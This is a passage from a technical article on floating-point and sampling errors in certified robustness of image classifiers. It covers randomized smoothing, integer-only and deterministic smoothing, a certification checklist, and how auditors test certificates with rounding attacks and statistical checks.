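Voráček and Hein tested 18 networks, each on 500 CIFAR-10 images or 1,000 ImageNet images. The largest difference at any radius was one percentage point, in favour of exact sampling. It occurred at a radius of 3σ with 10,000 votes, where an image qualifies only if at most three votes go to other labels, so chance alone can change whether a few images qualify. The other differences were smaller and went in both directions.

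These networks had trained on Gaussian noise without the rounding step and still lost nothing. That is plausible, because a rounding error of half a brightness step is tiny next to noise of 127 steps. A user can therefore add exact sampling to an existing network without retraining it.

### Inputs that are not on the grid

The shift works only if every input value is a whole number of steps. Image files satisfy this, but some preprocessing breaks it. A program that resizes photographs in floating point has to round the result back to 256 levels before certifying, and the certificate then applies to the resized image.

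The output grid should also match the input levels. Voráček and Hein report that the number of breakpoints is roughly proportional to the least common multiple of the two resolutions. Inputs in steps of 1/255 and a grid in steps of 1/256 have almost no points in common, so the program would need 256 times as many breakpoints.

One of the two options they describe for real-valued inputs, such as sensor readings, is to compute a separate table for each input value, which preserves the full radius but is slow. At four minutes per table, an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, would take more than eight days on a single core. A grid with only two points needs one breakpoint per value, which makes this approach feasible, but the network then receives very coarse data.

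The cheaper option is to round the input x to the nearest grid point x′ and certify that. If the label is constant within r of x′, it is constant within

r − ‖x − x′‖

of x, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. With a grid spacing of 1/1000, each coordinate moves by at most 1/2000, so for 3,072 coordinates the reduction is at most

√3072/2000 ≈ 0.028.

The appendix of Voráček and Hein gives 0.055 for this case, twice the correct value. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, the reduction would be up to 0.19, so larger inputs need a finer grid.

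The reduced radius of r − 0.028 applies to a smoothed classifier that accepts any real input, but the fast sampler can run that classifier only at grid points. A product would normally round each submitted input at prediction time as well. This rounding could move an attacker's input by another 0.028 in the unfavourable direction, so the safe reduction for such a product is 0.055.

### Integer-only smoothing

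Some chips for phones and embedded devices have no floating-point unit. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, adapted smoothing to these chips by adding integer noise to the input of a network with 8-bit integer weights and activations. On a desktop processor, the time to certify an image fell from 194.4 seconds to 55.8 for CIFAR-10 and from 159.9 to 29.5 for Caltech-101 (photographs of about a hundred kinds of object). Certified accuracy was similar to that of the floating-point networks.

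Lin and colleagues use the discrete Gaussian from differential privacy, which gives each whole number i a probability proportional to the height of the bell curve at i. Voráček and Hein use a slightly different distribution, the discretized normal, which gives i a probability equal to the area under the curve between i − ½ and i + ½. The smoothing theorem applies directly to the discretized normal because it is a rounded Gaussian. The discrete Gaussian is not a rounded Gaussian with the same σ, so Lin and colleagues needed their own theorem.

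Their proof has gaps. It starts correctly from the worst-case classifier, which returns A on one side of a flat boundary. The next step should calculate how much the probability of that side falls when the centre of the noise moves by δ, but it sets the probability around x + δ equal to the probability around x. If that were true, the label would never change, however large δ was. The step also doesn't use the limit on the radius.

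Voráček and Hein object to an earlier step. The proof assumes that for any p, some half-space has probability exactly p. Because the noise is discrete, its inverse distribution function is a step function, so two different values of p can lead to the same half-space, which cannot have both probabilities. They also point out that the formula can return only radii that are multiples of the grid spacing, although the distance between two images can be √2 steps. In the workshop version, they left open whether the certificates were merely weaker than necessary, but in the conference version they concluded that nobody can rely on the method's correctness.

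The proof also assumes the noise is spread equally in every direction, as true Gaussian noise is. Integer noise in several coordinates lacks this symmetry, so its distribution along a diagonal differs from its distribution along an axis.

In practice the radii are probably close to correct, because the two kinds of noise are almost the same on a grid of 256 levels. By a rough calculation, any probability differs between them by at most about 0.0018 for a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.12, and about 0.0001 with σ = 0.5. Allowing for this difference at both x and x + δ in the ordinary formula would reduce the radius for a unanimous vote out of 100,000 from 3.81σ to 2.90σ when σ = 0.12 and to 3.58σ when σ = 0.5.

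Switching the noise is simpler because steps 3 to 5 of the exact procedure use only integer comparisons and additions. An integer-only chip can run them with one precomputed table and look up the radius for each vote count in another. Lin and colleagues rejected rounded Gaussian noise partly because they expected the rounding error to be hard to calibrate. That concern applies to rounding the noise before adding it to an arbitrary input. If the input is on the same grid as the rounded noise, rounding before or after the addition gives the same result, so the theorem needs no correction.

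### Smoothing without random samples

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids random sampling for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The method picks a threshold for each pixel value instead of adding noise, and the network's input shows only which side of the threshold the value is on.

In the basic version, the pixel value x runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold s is uniform between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5 and serves as the noise level. If s is below 1, it splits the range of x in two, and the network receives the midpoint of the part that contains x. If s is 1 or more, the network receives 0.5 regardless of x.

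For image files the thresholds can lie halfway between brightness levels, so each has only 2λ · 255 possible values. The thresholds of different pixels do not need to be independent, because the proof adds up the effect of each pixel change separately. The program can therefore derive all thresholds from a single number, for example by giving each pixel a fixed offset and wrapping around at 2λ. Running the network once for each value of that number gives the exact vote shares, which takes 1,020 runs instead of 100,000 when λ = 2.

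Changing one pixel by one brightness step moves it across one threshold, which alters exactly one of the 1,020 copies. An attack of m steps in total can therefore change at most m votes and reduce the leading class's margin by at most 2m. If class A gets 900 votes and class B gets 120, the margin is 780, so no attack of fewer than 390 steps can change the label. With pixel values scaled to 0–1, this is an L1 radius of 390/255, or about 1.53.

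This removes most of the errors described in the earlier sections. It uses no random generator, Gaussian sampler, confidence bound or inverse of Φ, and α is zero. The comparison with the threshold is exact if the program does it in integers. The network must still return the same label for the same copy every time it runs, so changes in hardware, precision or batch remain a risk.

The drawback is that the method certifies L1 distance, which gives only weak L2 guarantees. An L1 radius of 1.53 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an L2 radius of only 1.53/√3072, about 0.028, because a small change to every pixel has a large L1 length. Levine and Feizi report much larger L1 radii than earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their method does not replace Gaussian smoothing for L2. They mention a concurrent method for deterministic L2 certificates, but its running time grows exponentially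 with the number of coordinates unless another technique first reduces the input to a few dimensions.

### Whether researchers use exact sampling

Exact sampling does not appear to have become standard practice. When a software directory last checked the code released with Cohen and colleagues' paper, in 2025, it had not changed since May 2019. That code predates the exact sampler by three years, so anyone who builds on it has to replace the sampling step to get exact sampling. In 2026, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* certified a released network without claiming protection against floating-point attacks. These two examples don't show how common exact sampling is, but a reader should not assume that a published radius comes from it unless the paper says so.

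### A checklist from noise to radius

1. Obtain the classifier's weights and the test inputs first. Load the weights into your own code for a standard architecture, and only then draw a secret seed for a cryptographically secure generator.
2. Store each input as whole brightness steps, and convert σ to the same unit. Use one σ for all inputs, or certify the choice of σ separately.
3. Make the rounding and clipping part of the classifier, and ship them with the product.
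4. Compute the breakpoints in arbitrary precision, round them down and store them as 64-bit integers. As a check, the stored breakpoints for i and −i − 1 must add up to 2⁶⁴ − 1.
5. Give each processor its own stream of random integers, so that no two draw the same noise. If all images share one batch of noise, keep it secret until every input is fixed.
6. Look up the noise, add the pixel value and clip, all in integers. Convert to floating point only after that.
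7. Run the network in evaluation mode with the precision, library version, batch size and hardware that the product will use. Run some copies twice in shuffled batches and compare the labels.
8. Choose the candidate label from a small first batch. Fix the size of the main batch in advance and draw it fresh.
9. Keep every copy in the total. Flagged copies, copies that overflow and copies that a confidence filter discards all count against the candidate label.
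10. Compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, passing 2α if the library returns a two-sided interval. Divide α if you compute several bounds or allow several attempts.
11. Read the radius from a table that you have calculated in high precision and rounded down. No radius may exceed the ceiling for the number of votes, which is 3.81σ for 100,000.
12. For real-valued inputs, subtract the largest possible rounding distance, and subtract it twice if the product also rounds what users submit. Round this distance up.
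13. Certify the one-line false example at 210/255 with σ = 0.5. A radius near 0.6 is correct, while 1.26 or 1.9 means that the program still adds noise in floating point.
14. Publish σ, k, α, the number of votes, the number of flagged copies, the generator and the hardware along with the certificates.

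## Testing a certificate by attack

The false example at 210/255 shows whether a program still contains one known error. An auditor can look for other errors by attacking the certificate, since a single input within the claimed radius that gets a different label refutes it.

Ordinary attacks are poorly suited to finding rounding errors. They search for a nearby input that the model labels differently and usually stop slightly beyond the claimed radius, but rounding often overstates the radius only in its last digits. Jin and colleagues found an error in the 13th decimal place for one image of a handwritten digit. They developed a method called rounding search to find adversarial examples in such narrow gaps.

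### The rounding search

The method has three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the input reaches another label soonest.
2. Move the input in that direction by the full claimed radius.
3. Replace the coordinates of this change with neighbouring floating-point values, and keep any combination that stays within the radius and changes the label.

For a linear classifier, step 1 is easy because the weights give the direction. An example with arithmetic rounded to three significant digits shows why step 3 is needed. Suppose the classifier adds the two coordinates of its input and returns A if the sum is positive. The input (1, 0) has a sum of 1, so its true distance to the boundary is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. The program rounds √2 to 1.41, divides 1 by 1.41 and reports a radius of 0.709. The certificate is false because it covers points beyond the boundary.

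Step 2 lowers each coordinate by 0.709/1.41, which rounds to 0.503. That changes the label, but the change has length 0.711, so it lies outside the claimed radius and refutes nothing. The attack's own rounding has carried it too far. Step 3 tries nearby values, and every change in the table makes the sum negative:

| Change to (1, 0) | New sum | Exact length | Length with ordinary rounding | Upper limit of length |
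|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.503, −0.503) | −0.006 | 0.7113 | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| (−0.501, −0.502) | −0.003 | 0.7092 | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| (−0.501, −0.501) | −0.002 | 0.7085 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| (−0.500, −0.501) | −0.001 | 0.7078 | 0.708 | 0.709 |

Jin and colleagues run the search in two settings, shown in the last two columns. In the weak setting, the program computes the length of the change with ordinary rounding. In the strong setting, it uses the upper limit from interval arithmetic, which is never below the true length.

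The weak setting accepts the last three changes in the table. One of them, (−0.501, −0.502), is a false alarm because its true length, 0.7092, is just over the radius of 0.709. The strong setting accepts only (−0.500, −0.501). It has no false alarms about distance, but it misses (−0.501, −0.501), which is also a valid refutation.

### Results on linear classifiers

Jin and colleagues tested 10,000 linear classifiers for each input size D from 1 to 100 coordinates. They drew the weights, the constant and one input per classifier at random between −1 and 1, and tried D² neighbouring changes per input. A linear classifier's radius is exact in real arithmetic, so no attack should succeed. In float64, the success rate rose with D and levelled off at about 50% in the weak setting. In the strong setting it was about 5%.

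The weak rate levels off near one half because rounding is about as likely to make a radius too small as too large, and there is no adversarial example within a radius that is too small. Jin and colleagues checked this by bounding each true radius with interval arithmetic and searching between the bounds for the largest radius without a violation. The computed radius was too large in about half of the trials, typically by around 10⁻¹⁵. With few coordinates the rate is lower because the program performs fewer operations and accumulates less error, and probably also because there are fewer representable points between the true and computed radii.

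They also trained 45 linear support vector machines (classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples), one for each pair of MNIST digits. They attacked about 2,000 test images per classifier, with 5,000 candidates for each image. In the weak setting, the attack succeeded against 44 of the 45 classifiers, on up to 23.24% of the images for a single classifier. In the strong setting, the highest success rate for any classifier was 0.16%.

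The strong rate is probably so low because the length of a change to an MNIST image is computed from a sum of 784 squares. Interval arithmetic rounds every operation up, so the errors accumulate, whereas under ordinary rounding they partly cancel. The upper limit on the length can then exceed the true length by more than the program overstated the radius.

An exact comparison avoids both false alarms and missed refutations. Every floating-point number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two, so a program can compute the squared distance exactly and compare it with the exact square of the radius, without taking a square root. In the table, this test accepts (−0.501, −0.501) and (−0.500, −0.501) and rejects the other two. The program should measure the distance between the stored original input and the stored changed input, because adding the change to the input rounds again.

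The attack tests each input at the largest radius the program will certify, where even a tiny rounding error can make the certificate false. These success rates therefore do not mean that half of all linear certificates are false in practice. A user who asks whether the label holds within 0.5 gets a wrong answer only if the true distance to the decision boundary is below 0.5 by no more than the rounding error. If the true distances are spread over a range of about 1 and the error is 10⁻¹⁵, a wrong answer occurs about once in 10¹⁵ inputs.

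Image formats make such errors even harder to exploit. The squared distance between two 8-bit images, measured in brightness steps, is a whole number. An error of 10⁻¹³ in a radius of 1 changes the squared radius by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ in those units, which brings additional images into range for only about one radius in 77 million. The attack on the support vector machines uses pixel values between the brightness levels, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

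### Subtracting a margin

A margin of 10⁻¹⁰ would have stopped the attack on the random classifiers, but no fixed margin works for inputs of every size. Jin and colleagues could still attack one linear classifier after subtracting a margin of 0.1. In that classifier, the coordinates lie between −10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵. Float64 numbers just below 10¹⁵ are 0.125 apart, so rounding a single coordinate can cause an error of more than half the margin.

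Interval arithmetic, which bounds the error for each input, cut the attack's success rate on the random classifiers to zero for every number of coordinates. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this fix only on linear classifiers and left its use in other verifiers to future work.

### Results on neural network verifiers

Near any given input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier, because each unit is either on or off. To find the attack direction, the program zeroes the outgoing weights of the units that are off and multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers. The product has one row of weights for each label. The target label's row minus the current label's row gives the direction that closes the gap between their scores fastest.

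Moving the input can switch units on or off, so the program recalculates the direction after every step. Jin and colleagues used steps of length 10⁻⁵, so moving a distance of 1 takes 100,000 steps. The attack took about 30 seconds per image.

The attacked verifiers only check whether a given radius is safe. The attack therefore first finds an image that the model labels differently from the original, measures the distance between the two, and runs the verifier with exactly that distance as the radius. If the verifier certifies that radius, the certificate covers an image known to have a different label.

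The table shows the results for three small networks on MNIST. In two of them, training kept the weights and constants of the hidden layers positive, so the ReLU units stay on and the network acts as a linear classifier.

| Verifier | Network | Adversarial images found | Certified anyway | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | Two labels, positive weights | 2,078 | 53 | 2.6% |
| Mixed-integer | Ten labels, positive weights | 8,406 | 5,108 | 60.76% |
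| Mixed-integer | Ten labels, ordinary weights | 9,671 | 1,531 | 15.83% |

The mixed-integer verifier probably did better on the ordinary network because the attack was weaker there. If the network is effectively linear, the attack moves straight to the nearest boundary and stops just beyond it. With ordinary weights, the attack may take a longer route, and the ball around the original image then contains adversarial images well beyond the boundary. The verifier can find one of these and correctly refuse to certify.

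Rounded sums may not be the only cause of these false certificates. Mixed-integer solvers accept constraint violations smaller than a set tolerance, commonly about 10⁻⁶. The attack's final step passes the boundary by at most 10⁻⁵, so some of the adversarial images probably fall within that tolerance.

As with the linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues chose radii at the boundary. Their result for the ordinary network is still stronger evidence than the earlier attack by Jia and Rinard, who darkened each image until the verifier only just certified it, because Jin and colleagues started from unmodified test images and an ordinary trained network and changed only the requested radius.

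### The disputed attack on smoothing

Jin and colleagues also report successful attacks on randomized smoothing. In the 2024 revision of their paper, the base classifier is a three-layer network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. They found the attack direction on the base classifier, moved the image within the claimed radius and ran the smoothed classifier on 1,000 neighbouring images. The table gives the share of certified images on which the attack succeeded, for α = 0.001:

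| Noise level σ | 100 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

The failure probability α allows about two false certificates among the 2,115 images, too few to explain the attack's 182 successes at σ = 3 with 100 votes. Either the certificates are false for another reason, or some of the counted successes are not real.

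In an earlier version of the paper, the attack tried 10,000 candidates per image, and Voráček and Hein could not reproduce it. They objected that the attack appeared to accept a candidate as adversarial if a plain majority of sampled votes went to another label, which can happen by chance. They also objected that it ran the sampled classifier on many candidates without correcting for the number of attempts. The attack described in the revised paper still has both features.

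The size of this effect can be calculated. Suppose that label A has a true probability of 0.65 at every candidate, so that the smoothed classifier returns A and the certificate is correct. With 100 votes, another label wins a majority in only 0.07% of cases. But over 1,000 candidates with fresh noise for each, it wins at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00074)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 52%.

An attacker who tries neighbouring images is repeating the vote at almost the same point. If each of the 784 pixel values moves by 10⁻⁶, the image moves by 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. With σ = 3, the smoothing theorem implies that this changes the probability of A by at most about 0.000004. Unless the base classifier reacts to the last bits of its input, trying 1,000 neighbours does little more than give the attacker 1,000 chances at a lucky vote.

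Rounding the radius should not matter here either. If 90 of 100 votes go to A, the certified radius is 0.76σ, whereas a true probability of 0.9 supports a radius of 1.28σ. An error in the last digits is negligible next to this gap.

Sampling noise also seems to explain the table better than rounding does, although this is an inference that Jin and colleagues did not test. At σ = 3, the success rate falls from 8.81% to 0.38% when the number of votes rises from 100 to 10,000. More votes do not reduce rounding errors, and they usually increase the certified radius, so an input that truly has another label would normally remain inside it. However, more votes make a wrong majority by chance much rarer. At a true probability of 0.65, a wrong majority among 10,000 votes is practically impossible.

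An exception to this pattern appears in the earlier version of the paper, where the success rate on a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5 rose from 0.4% with 100 votes to 2.2% with 10,000. Sampling noise could explain this too, because more votes move the claimed radius closer to the true boundary, where class A's lead is small. If A's true probability there is 50.5%, a majority of 10,000 votes is wrong about 16% of the time, so at least one wrong result among 10,000 candidates is almost certain.

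Jin and colleagues advise caution about the smoothing results because of the method's failure rate, and they list as a limitation that they did not study how the attack's success rate relates to it. Their experiment therefore does not establish that any smoothing certificate was false. Some may have been, since the program added noise in floating point and its certificates had no valid proof.

### What a refutation has to show

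Voráček and Hein ask for a confidence interval at the candidate, in addition to the one at the original input. Together with the exact distance, this leads to the following test for a smoothing certificate:

1. Certify the input x, and record the label A and the radius R.
2. Search for an adversarial example in any way, with any number of votes. Then fix one candidate x′ and the rival label B that seems to win there.
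3. Compute the squared distance between x and x′ exactly, and check that it is less than R².
4. Draw a fresh batch of votes at x′, and test whether B is more likely than A.
5. Certify x again with fresh votes, and check whether the new radius also contains x′.

Step 4 uses only the votes for A and B. If A were at least as likely as B, each of these votes would go to B with probability at most 1/2, so the auditor can calculate how often chance alone would produce the observed count. Ignoring the votes for other labels is safe here because the test only determines which of two labels leads at a single point, whereas *AuditVotes* made the error of using the vote shares to draw conclusions about other points.

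The search can use any number of candidates, because the fresh votes in step 4 play no part in choosing among them. If the auditor runs step 4 on several candidates and reports a refutation when any of them passes, the candidates must share the permitted error, as repeated certification attempts do. The table shows how many votes B needs if the chance of a false alarm is to stay below 0.001:

| Fresh votes for A or B | Plain majority | One candidate tested | 1,000 candidates tested |
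|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 66 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 5,001 | about 5,155 | about 5,240 |
| 100,000 | 50,001 | about 50,490 | about 50,750 |

Using 1,000 small batches of votes to find the best candidate and one large batch to test it takes fewer votes than fully testing every candidate. If the auditor attacks many images, the permitted error must also cover all of them together. With 500 images and a false-alarm probability of 0.001 for each, up to about 40% of runs would report at least one refutation by chance.

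Step 5 distinguishes an unlucky certificate from a faulty program. Once step 4 has shown that x′ has another label, any certificate for A that contains x′ is false. A sound program issues such a certificate with probability at most 0.001 per run, so the probability that it does so in both of two further runs is at most one in a million. Both runs must use new noise instead of a stored batch.

The twelve false certificates that Khilji and colleagues confirmed for *AuditVotes* meet a similar standard.

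Deterministic certificates don't require votes, so the auditor only has to check the distance and the label. The label must come from the function that the certificate covers, because an image can refute a claim about the network in real arithmetic without refuting one about the deployed program, and vice versa. If the certificate covers the network in real arithmetic, the auditor has to evaluate the scores in exact fractions or bound them with intervals. If it covers the deployed program, the auditor has to run that program on the machine where it will run in deployment.

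### Finding errors before the label changes

A smoothing certificate implies more than a constant label. The theorem also guarantees A a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

at every point at distance d. An auditor can test this minimum at any distance, and a clear violation shows that the procedure is wrong even if the label has not changed.

Comparing vote counts at a perturbed point with the certificate's bound can expose errors that a search for a new label would miss. In the units error described earlier, the noise has σ = 0.125 but the formula uses σ = 0.5. If the base classifier is linear and A has a probability of 99.99% at x, its probability at a point 0.25 closer to the boundary is 95.7%, while the program's σ implies at least 99.94%. Of 10,000 fresh votes at that point, about 430 would be against A instead of at most about six, although A would still win easily.

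The auditor should fix the point before drawing the votes, as in step 4, then use a lower bound p for x and an upper bound for the changed input, splitting the permitted error between them. A violation shows that the program's radius has no valid basis, but not that the certificate is false, because the label is still A at the tested point. The auditor can then look for a label change farther out.

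### When the search finds nothing

An attack's failure to find an adversarial example is weak evidence that a certificate is valid, because the attack may miss examples that exist. Jin and colleagues found that two standard attacks, projected gradient descent and the method of Carlini and Wagner, could not find adversarial examples just inside an overstated radius. An auditor who used only these attacks on the random linear classifiers could have reported no violations, although about half of the radii were too large.

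If an attack fails on 1,000 randomly chosen certificates, one can be 95% confident that it would refute fewer than 0.3% of such certificates. The share of false certificates may be higher, because the attack can miss some. Similarly, Murray's search on unmodified Lipschitz-certified networks found no violations at the usual radii, but this does not rule out false certificates there.

Trying every possible input is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If none is at either end of its range, there are 2³⁰⁷² ways to raise or lower every number by one brightness step. That makes more than 10⁹²⁴ images, all at a distance of only 0.22 from the original.

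A search therefore needs a clue about where to look, and a dishonest supplier can remove that clue. Most attacks follow the slope of the classifier's scores, but the constructed classifiers that recognise reachable values have no useful slope, because their label depends on whether the last bits of two numbers match. Random changes of one brightness step refute the certificate of the classifier that stores a single image, but only an auditor who suspects a rounding trick would try them.

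The result also holds only for the machine that ran the search, because rounding differs between convolution routines. An auditor who reports a failed search should state the hardware and precision, how they chose the images, which attacks they ran, how many steps and candidates each attack used, and how many votes each candidate received.
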